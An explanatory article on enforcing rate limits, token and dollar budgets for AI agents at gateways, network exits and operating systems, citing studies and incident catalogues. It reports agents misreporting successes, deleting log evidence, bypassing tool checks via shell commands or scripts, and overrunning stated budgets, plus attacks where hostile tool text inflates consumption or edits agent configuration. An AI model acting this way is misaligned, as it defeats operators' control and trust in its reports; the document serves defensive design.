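# Rate limits and resource budgets for AI agents, enforced from outside the agent

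## What limits on agents are, and why they sit outside the agent

A rate limit caps how much of something a program may use per unit of time, and a budget caps how much it may use altogether. Both are old tools of computer networking. Web servers refuse clients that send requests too quickly, returning status code 429 ("Too Many Requests"), and data centres use rate limits to divide their capacity among customers.

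Rate limits and budgets can also be applied to AI agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool (a program it can call, such as a database search), reads the result and chooses again. Often nobody approves the individual steps, and they can come faster than anyone could watch. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, pays for all of them. But the operator can count the agent's requests where they go out and refuse any that exceed a set amount. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation or, usually, reading what it sends.

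### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The agent assembles a prompt from its instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model over the network. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the agent runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which Bolin notes could take hundreds of tool calls.

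Take a small example, a shop's support agent. It has a model at an outside provider, a tool that queries the order database and a tool that sends email. A customer writes that a parcel hasn't arrived. The agent calls the model, which asks for the order record. The agent queries the database, appends the record and calls the model again, which now asks for an email to the courier. The email goes out, the agent appends the confirmation, and a third model call produces the answer to the customer. That is three model calls, one query and one email, and each step uses something up or lets something out:

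| Step | What it uses | What leaves the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model tokens (the units of text by which the provider bills), and so money | The whole prompt, with everything the agent has read so far |
| Database query | A connection, and the database's processor time | Nothing, if the shop runs its own database |
| Appending the result | Memory, and extra tokens in every later model call | Nothing yet |
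| Email | The shop's sending allowance, and its reputation with mail services | A message to an outsider |
| The agent's own program, throughout | Processor time and memory | Nothing |

The third row is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for developers using Claude, describes a three-round task in which the agent resends the full history every time. The first request carries about 20 tokens, the second about 7,800 and the third about 13,000. Bolin accepts that the data sent over a conversation therefore grows quadratically, so a task with twice as many rounds sends roughly four times as much. Providers can reuse computation on the unchanged part of the prompt, which brings the growth in computation back towards linear. Even so, an agent that repeats itself without making progress wastes more per round late in a long task than at the start.

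### The boundary and the three kinds of limit

The deployment boundary is the set of points through which all of an agent's model calls, tool calls, network traffic and use of machine resources must pass. An enforcement point is a component at that boundary that admits, delays or refuses requests, and that the agent cannot change. It is often a gateway, a server between the agent and the services it uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that tracks tokens and cost per task, per agent and per user. When a task exceeds its budget, the gateway ends the chain of calls and returns an error. These limits fail if the agent can bypass the gateway, so the operator also has to close other routes, for instance by keeping the passwords for the model and the database in the gateway.

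Every request that reaches the enforcement point has a payload and metadata. The payload is the content, such as prompts, arguments, files and text. The metadata is what the operator can know without reading the content: the sender, time, destination, size and duration of each request, and the number of requests.

A limit counts some quantity, its meter. The meter might be requests, tokens, dollars, bytes or seconds of processor time. The shop could set three kinds of limit on its support agent:

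- a rate limit of 20 emails an hour;
- a budget of 50 cents of model use per customer complaint;
- a concurrency limit of three database queries in progress at once.

Rate limits, budgets and concurrency limits don't substitute for one another. An agent that keeps to 20 emails an hour can still send 3,360 in a week. A weekly budget of 3,360 emails would cap the total at that number but let the agent send all of them in the first few minutes. Neither limit protects the database from a few enormous queries running at once, so that requires a concurrency limit.

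Runs in Docker's agent software have no budget by default, but the operator can cap a run's spending, tokens or working time, according to the documentation page *Budget*. If a run crosses a limit, the software stops it and shows a message naming that limit. Systems have refused requests over a quota for decades, as *Token Budgets* (2026) points out, but quotas are harder to enforce for language models because nobody knows the exact cost of a call until it has finished.

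All of these limits restrict how much an agent does, regardless of whether its actions are good or bad. The limit of 20 emails an hour would not stop the support agent from sending a single email with a thousand customers' home addresses in it. But if a courier's van burned down and the agent tried to send 200 accurate apologies, the limit would block 180 of them in the first hour, even though all of them were worth sending.

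*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, explicitly separates budgets from permission. Zhang writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". An operation goes ahead only if several independent checks all pass. These include checks that the agent has permission for that operation on that resource, that the operation falls within the current task, that a policy or a human approves it, and that the budget has room. Sending labelled information to an outside recipient requires a further check.

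### Advice and enforcement

There is a cheaper alternative, which is to tell the agent its limit and trust it to comply. Anthropic offers this as a feature. The operator states a total number of tokens for the whole loop, and the model receives a running countdown as it works. Anthropic calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and warns that Claude may run past the total if it is in the middle of something that would be worse to interrupt than to finish. The enforced figure is a separate setting that truncates one reply at a time, so on its own it puts no ceiling on a loop of many replies. (A soft limit, in the usual sense, is different again. The enforcement point imposes it from outside, but warns or slows the agent where a hard limit would refuse or stop it.)

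Advice about a budget helps an agent pace itself. An agent that can see its budget running down has a chance to wrap up and report what it found. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) applies this idea to tools, describing a tracker that adds a note to each round with the number of calls used and remaining for every tool.

Telling an agent its budget did little to reduce its token use in the one experiment that separates advice from enforcement. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model repair short faulty programs, with 544 runs in each condition. With no budget, a run used 10,088 tokens on average. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, a run used 9,281, about six times the budget. When the researchers enforced the same cap without mentioning it to the model, a run used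 630.

Enforcing the cap reduced the share of runs that fixed the program from 73.5% to 53.5%. Telling the agent about the enforced cap didn't recover the loss. Those runs succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% for runs whose prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The sixfold overrun probably shouldn't be generalized to other agents, because larger models may well follow a stated budget better, and the unenforced condition gave the agent only one sentence at the start, without Anthropic's live countdown.

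Even an agent that tries to comply has trouble forecasting how much of its budget it will need, and this problem does show up in large models. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five frontier models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software repair and running a warehouse. They replayed each run step by step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. In all twenty pairings of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still mostly judged the task feasible when 60% of the budget was gone, and warned that it was not only in the last fifth.

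The agent's own estimates are still useful. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Operators who want to save tokens should probably use both the agent's estimates and external enforcement, though only enforcement can guarantee a limit. Steinder and Franke, two researchers at IBM, write in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) that the platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

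### Three ways an agent overspends

The simplest case is a faulty agent that loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly steps with no effective condition to stop it. In its example, from the open-source project Bisheng, the code calls a model and checks whether the reply contains a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the code appends the exchange to the history and calls the model again. The history grows with each pass, and only the model's reply can end the loop, because the code sets no maximum number of rounds and no time limit.

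Hou and colleagues ran a scanner over 6,549 agent repositories. It flagged 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the repositories, but the scanner finds only loops that are visible in the structure of the code. It would miss an agent that retries a hopeless plan in slightly different words, so the true share could be much higher. Most popular agent frameworks already include a cap on rounds, but developers leave it out, set it wrongly or put it around the wrong code. This is a strong argument for a second limit at the boundary, where a mistake in the agent's code can't remove it.

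An attacker can also run up the bill by feeding the agent hostile text, even if the agent's code is fine. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this for an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads, such as documents, database records or error messages. The attacker can plant padding that stays in the prompt and is billed again on every later call, make a tool return something huge, or supply errors that keep the agent retrying. A customer who can write in the "delivery notes" field of an order could feed the support agent such text.

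The agent may still answer the complaint correctly, and then the only sign of trouble is the invoice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that measured costs per query up to 658 times higher. Their defence records spending in a gateway that neither the agent nor the attacker can modify, and their bound assumes that nobody has broken into the gateway. An attacker can also use hostile text for purposes other than waste, such as getting the agent to email customer records to a stranger. A cap on outgoing volume would limit how much data leaves, but the first records would still get out.

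The hardest case is an agent that pursues its task by means its operator did not allow, which can happen without an attacker. Suppose the shop tells its agent to notify every affected customer today, and the gateway refuses every email after the twentieth. If the agent can also run programs, it might write a script that sends the rest through another mail service. Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure can report successes that didn't happen, delete evidence from logs and take covert actions to avoid giving up on a task. They draw this from other people's work, take no measurements of their own and don't estimate how common such behaviour is.

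But it does change what the operator can rely on. The operator can trust a looping agent's reported token use if the program around the agent reports it accurately. In this case, the operator has to assume that the agent's own reports may be false, that it may alter any counter it can write to, and that it may try to get around a refusal. A limit designed under these assumptions will also hold against a loop or a planted instruction, which is the main reason to design for this case even if it is rare.

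### How much the enforcement point reads

A limit is payload-blind if it decides from metadata alone. Blindness comes in grades, because an operator can give the enforcement point more or less to work with. Each row of this table adds something to the row above it:

| What the enforcement point has | What it can limit for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Packet sizes and times | Total bytes per hour, with model calls and emails mixed together |
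| Destination | Separate limits for the model provider, the database and the mail server |
| Type of operation | Separate limits for reading an order and changing one |
| Usage figures reported by the provider | Tokens and dollars |
| Full content | Anything a program can judge from the text; no longer payload-blind |

The row on usage figures needs a qualification. Anthropic returns the token count in the same response as the model's text, so a gateway that reads the count has to handle the response unencrypted. The same applies to the type of operation when the tool's name is inside the request. Such a gateway ignores the text only because of its rules, and could read it if those rules changed. Only an enforcement point that works from sizes, times and destinations can work on traffic it cannot decrypt.

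Operators may prefer blind limits, which don't depend on reading what the agent sends, for several reasons. A limiter that needs no keys can sit on a network link without weakening the encryption between the agent and the services it calls. The support agent's prompts are full of names, addresses and complaints, and a limiter that never stores them can't leak them. Blind limits are also fast, since comparing a counter with a number takes almost no time, while judging a long prompt may require another model call.

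Systems that screen an agent's prompts and outputs for bad behaviour often use another language model, and Steinder and Franke object that this brings randomness into enforcement that should be deterministic. An attacker may also be able to mislead the screening model with text that misleads the agent. A counter doesn't depend on the text, so a gateway that allows twenty emails an hour refuses the twenty-first whatever its wording. But the gateway also treats two emails with the same metadata alike, even if one is an apology and the other is a stolen customer list, and changing the limit can't fix that.

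## Choosing what to count

A limit restricts only the quantity it counts, so an operator needs to count quantities that rise with the harm. No single quantity does this for every harm. An agent can empty an account with a few very large model calls, or pester ten thousand customers with emails that cost almost nothing.

### Requests, tokens and dollars

Requests are the easiest thing to count. The gateway adds one whenever the agent calls a service, without needing figures from the provider. The count tracks harm caused by repetition, such as an agent stuck in a loop or a service that collapses under too many calls, but it doesn't reflect the size of each request.

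Suppose the shop runs two more agents on a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One sorts complaints into categories, and the other reads whole case files and writes reports for the shop's insurer. Each makes 100 requests in an hour.

| | Complaint sorter | Report writer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Input tokens per request | 500 | 50,000 |
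| Output tokens per request | 20 | 2,000 |
| Cost per request | $0.0018 | $0.18 |
| Cost for the hour | $0.18 | $18 |

The report writer costs a hundred times as much as the sorter, but a limit of 100 requests an hour allows both. If the shop cut the limit to 10 to cap the report writer's spending at $1.80, the sorter would have to stop after spending less than two cents.

Operators use call counts as a stand-in for money. In *Token Budgets*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested this by running a task with a retry loop and a spending cap of $0.0054 under the round limits in three popular agent frameworks. With an Anthropic model, spending reached about fourteen times the cap. A tighter round limit would have reduced the overshoot, but the right limit is different for every model and task.

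Counting model tokens accounts for the size of each call. The gateway can keep separate totals for input and output by adding up the token counts that the provider returns with each reply. Token counts also track the load on the model, which matters to operators who run a model on their own machines and get no bill for each call.

Token counts track money less well, because prices differ so much between models. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary requests to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A typical request used about 55,000 tokens with DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 61,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At list prices, the first cost 0.8 cents and the second 18.7 cents, which is 24 times as much for 11% more tokens. Even within one model, output usually costs more than input, and providers often discount input they have recently processed.

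To count dollars, the gateway multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price and adds the charges for any other paid services. This is the most direct measure when the harm to prevent is a large bill. The provider's invoice is authoritative, but it arrives too late to stop the spending. The gateway's running total is an estimate, and it will be wrong if the price list is out of date or if a reply lacks usage figures, which Khan notes may happen when the client cancels the reply partway through.

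A dollar budget also doesn't protect against harmful actions that cost little to run. The support agent could delete every order in the database for the price of one short model call.

### Connections, tool calls, writes, bytes and processor time

A database accepts only so many connections at a time. If the support agent opens connections and never closes them, the shop's website may be unable to reach the database, even if the agent sends hardly any requests. The database can count open connections, and so can a network device, which can detect connections opening and closing without decrypting them. The count doesn't reflect how a connection is used, since one connection can carry a thousand quick queries or a single query that runs for an hour.

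Counting tool calls by type lets the shop allow 500 order lookups an hour but only 10 refunds. A gateway can enforce these limits if it can see the tool's name, and the server behind the tool can enforce them without a gateway. Counting calls works less well for tools that run programs, because one call can start a program that sends a thousand emails. When Dong and colleagues gave agents a tedious procedure to follow, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote scripts to get through it. The shop should therefore also count emails at the mail server.

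The number of writes, or operations that change stored data, tracks how much damage somebody will later have to undo. A gateway would normally have to inspect each query to tell whether it writes. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent a read-only database account and another that can also write, and counting the queries sent through the second.

It's better to count changed rows than statements, because one statement can delete every order. Before a change becomes permanent, most databases can report how many rows it affected, so a component in front of the database can cancel a change that is too large. But a row count can't be used to tell a correct refund from a fraudulent one.

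Counting the bytes an agent sends out helps track data loss, and it works at any point on the agent's route to the network, even if the traffic is encrypted. But valuable data can be small. A thousand home addresses take up perhaps 60 kilobytes, only slightly more than a 13,000-token prompt at roughly four characters of English per token, and the support agent may send many such prompts in a day. A single total for all traffic would hide the theft of the addresses among ordinary model calls. Separate totals for each destination would make the theft easier to spot, since the agent has little reason to send 60 kilobytes to a courier.

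Processor time is the time the agent's own programs spend running on their machine's processors. The operating system measures it, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's reports. A program that is waiting uses almost none, even if it is holding gigabytes of memory. The measurement also leaves out work that the agent sends to other machines. A badly written query might use a few milliseconds of processor time on the agent's machine but keep the database busy for minutes.

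### A catalogue of overruns

Khan's main contribution is a record of how budgets have failed in practice. Khan selected agent projects on GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in January 2026, and either offered some kind of cost limit or had a fault report whose title mentioned an overrun. Khan then searched these projects' fault reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit".

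The catalogue includes 110 of 167 candidate reports and covers 21 projects from 2023 to 2026. Khan classes 63 as confirmed overruns that a user experienced. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. A further 14 are requests for a limit, and 5 are borderline. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days because the feature that condenses long histories in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck in a loop.

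Khan also sorted the entries by mechanism. These counts cover all 110 entries, not just the 63 confirmed overruns:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 |
| Prompts that swell as the agent works | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature, or one that doesn't work | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
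| Settings for the provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

A limit on requests would probably catch many of the retry loops, but it would do little about growing prompts. One entry describes a single model call of up to 2 million tokens. The 22 entries on cost visibility suggest that metering can itself be a problem, since an operator who can't see what a call cost can't enforce a dollar budget. When an agent delegates work, its sub-agents can together exceed a shared budget if they check it at the same moment and each sees enough left for its own work.

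A second rater, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, coded the entries independently. The two agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance). For the mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44, so the row counts above are rough, although the raters agreed fairly well on cost visibility (0.78). The kappa of 0.837 supports the count of 63 only indirectly, because the raters didn't score the split into confirmed overruns, acknowledged gaps, requests and borderline cases, which Khan made separately.

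The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur, because they appear in projects that different teams built independently. It can't show how frequent they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported overruns, then searched for words that describe overruns, and nobody knows how many runs had no overrun. The catalogue also leaves out closed products. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agents in use also grew.

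Khan tried to reduce the selection problem by taking 20 popular agent projects with no filter for cost and reading 186 of their fault reports. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify. However, only one person coded this sample, and we can infer very little about the share of runs that end in an overrun from the share of projects that have ever had one. Khan also found no case where a fix came before any user had paid for the fault, but an overrun that somebody prevented would rarely produce a fault report.

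### Attacks that inflate consumption

Those reports mostly concern accidents, but an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses. OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a new edition of its top ten for language-model applications in August. "Unbounded consumption", its term for model use that an application fails to keep within limits, ranks sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It was tenth in the 2025 edition.

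The category covers more than runaway bills. In the 2025 edition, according to SC Media's summary, it also included attackers who send carefully crafted queries to copy a model. The new edition drew on thousands of real incidents, so the category's higher rank could reflect the new evidence as much as any increase in danger.

Three studies have measured how much a hostile tool or add-on can increase an agent's consumption. In each, the operator has already connected the agent to the tool or add-on, and its text leads the agent to do far more work than the task requires. The largest multiples the studies report are 16, 658 and 14,293. Most of the spread comes from differences in which quantities the researchers used to calculate the multiples and in how realistic the setting was.

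The factor of 658 that Chen and colleagues cite in their work on hostile text comes from a simulation. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, to simulated tools and gave them 464 simple requests from two public test sets. The hostile versions of the tools returned the correct result only after a series of long, pointless exchanges. On one test set, Mistral Large's average output per request rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, which is the 658-fold increase. The smallest increase for any model was about 65-fold.

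The answers stayed mostly correct. In one test set, the attack worked on Llama-3.3-70B and the model still solved the task on 96.2% of requests, while it solved 98.1% with non-malicious tools. Two specialized safety-judging models read the full record of each run and flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because nothing in the text looked dangerous. A token counter would have registered every attack. The attack also roughly halved the speed of an unrelated task on the same machines, a harm that a dollar budget would miss if the operator owned the hardware.

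Dong and colleagues tried a similar attack in a working installation of OpenClaw, with three production models. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. The multiples were probably smaller here partly because ordinary requests in a real deployment already carry thousands of tokens of instructions and history, which raises the baseline. The models also used scripts, which reduced how much they had to write themselves. In the worst cases, the cost rose from 1.9 cents to 28.6 cents for Gemini and from 18.7 cents to $1.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose run did not return the right answer. These ratios only approximate what the attack added, because they compare attacked requests with typical ones rather than with the same task without the attack.

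The figure of 14,293 is the least informative of the three. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, ran 243 sessions, most of them under attack, with six model families including GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. A session that starts with a tiny prompt therefore gets a very high ratio even if nothing is wrong. The harmless three-round task in Anthropic's documentation, with requests of about 20, 7,800 and 13,000 tokens, would have a ratio over 1,000.

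The dollar figures are easier to interpret. Of 69 attacked sessions with an available list price, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the cost comes from keeping old tool results in the prompt. Keeping them in full made sessions 21% to 36% more expensive on average than deleting or summarizing them. When the results were deleted, only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them succeeded with each provider. With short summaries, 10 of 12 succeeded with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other.

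### Counting the whole task

Developers often cap the length of each model reply, but the cap doesn't limit the number of replies. A task that makes *n* calls, each capped at *M* tokens, can produce up to *n* × *M* tokens. Zhou and colleagues capped every reply at 16,384 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B still averaged 81,830 output tokens per request on one test set, a total that five replies can reach without exceeding the cap.

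A cap on reply length doesn't restrict input. In the most expensive Gemini case that Dong and colleagues recorded, the model read 218,697 tokens over the whole task and wrote 1,273, so even a very strict cap would have made little difference to the bill.

Limiting the number of calls as well caps total output, but usually poorly. Fifteen calls of 16,384 tokens each come to 245,760 tokens, or $3.69 at the shop's price of $15 per million. Lowering either limit until the worst case is affordable would cut off legitimate tasks that make many small calls or a few long ones. The operator should instead add up actual use across all calls in the task, including those by sub-agents, and compare the total with the budget.

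The gateway then has to identify which task each call belongs to. The agent mustn't be able to choose the task label, or it could claim a fresh budget whenever the old one ran low. The shop could issue a separate access key for each complaint.

A cap on the total limits how much an attack can use but doesn't prevent the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped each session, the attack still succeeded against most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. An attacker who can start many tasks can also get many allowances. If a customer files 1,000 false complaints and the support agent has 50 cents for each, the shop could lose $500 without any task exceeding its budget. The shop therefore also needs a daily cap on the account's total.

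Metering several quantities per task can help stop an attack earlier. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on the size of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and the dollars spent. None of these limits requires interpreting the text. The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against the limits at three levels of strictness, and the limits stopped every attack. The growth limit usually triggered first, and without it five of the six types of attack lasted two to four rounds longer. At the middle setting, it raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs.

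Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also constructed attack sequences that kept prompt growth below its threshold. The other meters stopped these, and spending exceeded the 10-cent limit by at most half a cent. But in a separate test of 24 long, legitimate tasks, only 13 succeeded under a fixed 10-cent limit, compared with 22 when the software extended the budget after verifying progress.

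For the shop, the choice of meters might come out like this:

| Harm | Meter that bounds it | Where to count |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading a service with frequent calls | Requests per minute to that service | Gateway |
| Overspending on one task | Dollars, summed over all calls in the task | Gateway |
| Overspending through many small tasks | Dollars per account per day | Gateway, checked against the provider's bill |
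| Slowing a self-hosted model for other users | Tokens per minute and requests in progress | Model server |
| Using up the database's connections | Connections held open | Database, or a proxy in front of it |
| Too many refunds or emails | Calls to that tool | Gateway, and the payment or mail server |
| Mass changes to records | Rows changed | Database, before the change is permanent |
| Bulk loss of data | Bytes out, per destination | Network exit |
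| Taking over the machine's processors | Processor time | Operating system |

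## Placing limits where the agent cannot avoid them

A meter counts only what passes through it. If the support agent can run programs and reach a second mail service, it can send emails that bypass the gateway and the shop's limit of 20 an hour. The United States Air Force had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs, and the Air Force had to assume that one of them might be hostile.

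### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the solution favoured by the Air Force's panel of specialists. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, one component checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson calls this idea a reference monitor, and gives three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

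- every request must pass through it;
- the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that the commercial systems of the time did not meet the requirements. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Anderson concluded from the first requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements.

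For the support agent, "every request" means every model call, database query and email, including those made by scripts the agent writes and sub-agents it starts. Protection from tampering has to cover the counter, the limit, the clock that starts each new hour and the label that ties a call to a task.

The code for a counter and a comparison is short enough to check, but commercial gateways do much more. In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) describe one made by their employer, Redpanda. Besides enforcing token budgets, it chooses between model providers, switches to another if one fails, and screens text for hostile instructions. Each extra function adds code that could contain a way past the limit, so it may be better to keep the counting in a separate component.

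Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a limit written into the prompt meets none of the three requirements. The model reads the limit alongside the user's request and tool outputs, can't reliably tell them apart, and its actions run with the user's full authority. Li and colleagues compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found full equivalents for only 11 and listed resource quotas among the 65 that were missing.

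### What happens when agents can avoid a check

Even an agent that isn't hostile can bypass a check that covers only one of its routes to an action. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes tests of a gateway that authorizes tool calls, using two agent runtimes (the software that runs the agent's loop). At first, the runtimes' own tools for running commands, handling files and reading the web were left on, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

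Li and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The check on file writes is inside the file tool, so an agent can use a shell command to make a write that the tool refused. They also found that a task reported as stopped could still be running, because the software tracked a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. An operator who enforces a budget by relying on the agent's own software to stop a task could have the same problem. The tests show whether a boundary holds but don't measure how often agents cross it.

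Limits are also weak when they are stored in settings the agent can edit. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-source personal agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent changed its configuration in two of the four. One was IronClaw, which its developers designed for security and which runs tools in a sandbox that restricts what they can reach. The attacker could presumably have raised a spending limit stored in that configuration.

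The most useful comparison in their study is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw running unmodified inside a protective container with a network traffic filter. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 against NemoClaw. The container and filter prevented the attacker from changing the configuration and from making the agent fetch arbitrary web pages. But they didn't stop the agent from messaging strangers, which all four agents did.

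None of these findings is about budgets. The direct evidence on budgets is the small experiment by Nabi and colleagues, in which agents that were only told a limit used about six times as much. Still, it's hard to see why a budget limit would be more difficult to bypass than a file permission if it is stored in the same configuration and can be reached through the same tools.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guidance page for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop. It advises operators to check budgets before each call, because an alert afterwards can't prevent the spending. It also recommends doing this check at a gateway, where manipulated prompts are less likely to get round the limit. AWS sells such a gateway, but the advice would apply equally to other vendors' gateways.

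### The case for the network

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that the network is the natural place to enforce controls on agents. They start from the end-to-end argument, a network design principle from the 1980s, which holds that a function belongs at the endpoints when only they can perform it correctly and completely. Engineers often shorten this to "keep the network dumb". When the endpoint is an agent that an attacker can manipulate, it can't reliably block its own leaks, so by the same principle that function belongs elsewhere.

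Tran and colleagues also borrow from earlier network designs. In Ethane, a 2007 design, a central controller set the policy for a whole network and simple switches enforced it. This worked only if all traffic passed through the switches. A 2005 proposal went further and blocked a machine from contacting any other until a policy permitted it. Tran and colleagues want to restrict agents in the same way, giving each task a narrow set of permissions that the operator can withdraw.

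The design keeps policies in a control plane that the agents cannot reach. Each agent also has a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside it and intercepts its requests. The sidecar checks clear-cut requests against fixed rules, including access lists, tool permissions and rate limits. It sends other requests to an engine that can allow them, alter them, refuse them or pass them to a human, depending on the sensitivity of the data, the user's intent and the current task.

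Tran and colleagues include the second engine because they don't think fixed rules are enough. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but they can't stop it from telling an approved service too much. Sharing a patient's medical history may be appropriate in a health application but a serious breach in a restaurant booking, even if the agent is allowed to contact both services.

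This reservation applies fully to payload-blind limits. An engine that judges context has to read the content, and Tran and colleagues accept that an attacker might mislead it through the context the agent supplies. So an operator who wants blind limits can adopt only the fixed rules and needs some other protection against oversharing. The paper reports no experiments, and its case for the network rests on argument and on the record of the older systems.

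### Six places to put a limit

An operator could count an agent's resource use at the network or in several other places. These places differ in how much the operator can observe and how much the agent could interfere. The table assumes the agent can run its own code.

| Place | What the operator can observe there | What the agent could change | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the agent's own program | Tokens, rounds and tool calls made through that program | The counter, the limit and the program itself | Almost none |
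| Sidecar | Every request routed through it; tool names and token counts if it handles them unencrypted | The sidecar's settings or process, if it runs under the agent's user account; otherwise only the route, if another is open | One more program per agent, and a common store for shared limits |
| Gateway on another machine | As for a sidecar, but for all agents together | Only the route, if another is open | An extra network step, and a machine on which every agent depends |
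| Network exit | Destination, size and time of all traffic that leaves | Nothing at the exit, though it can choose what to send to a permitted destination | Little per request, but no token counts for encrypted traffic |
| Operating system or hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine) | Processes, files, connections, memory and processor time | Nothing, unless it has administrator rights or breaks out of the sandbox | Control of the machine and the skill to configure it |
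| Model provider | Tokens and charges for its own models | Nothing, unless it can manage the account or use a different one | Nothing to build, but only the limits that the provider offers |

A counter inside the agent's program is still worth having, since it adds almost no overhead and will stop an ordinary loop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a careful version, with a gate at the one point where an agent framework calls its tools and a scanner that looks for code that skips the gate. The scanner can't follow calls that are determined while the program is running, or calls inside other people's libraries. The paper claims only that the design makes accidental bypass harder, which is what a well-meaning developer needs. Neither the gate nor the scanner covers an agent that writes and runs its own script.

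*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the operating-system level, where it watches the host machine's input and output. The monitor therefore covers everything the agent does, whichever tool or script it uses, while a monitor that checks tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares. Full coverage depends on the sandbox having no other channel, and *Kairos* also assumes that its monitor is tamperproof and small. The operating system can't determine what a model call costs, because it handles the call only as encrypted bytes.

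The shop will probably need four of the six. The gateway can count tokens, dollars and emails, and the network exit can make sure the agent's traffic goes to the gateway. A monthly cap at the model provider, if the provider offers one, would protect the shop's account even if the gateway is misconfigured. Kernel limits on memory and processor time cover work that stays on the agent's machine.

An outside check can be fast. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for the gateway's own decision, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The request still has to travel to the gateway, but even the 53 milliseconds that another team reported for a check in a remote cloud service would be barely noticeable next to a model call.

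### Making the gateway unavoidable

Installing a gateway doesn't force the agent to use it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for approving high-risk actions by AI systems, explicitly assumes that the deployment has no other routes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of what it takes to hold an agent to a commitment, also relies on isolation to leave the agent no other way to act. The operator has to provide that isolation, in four steps.

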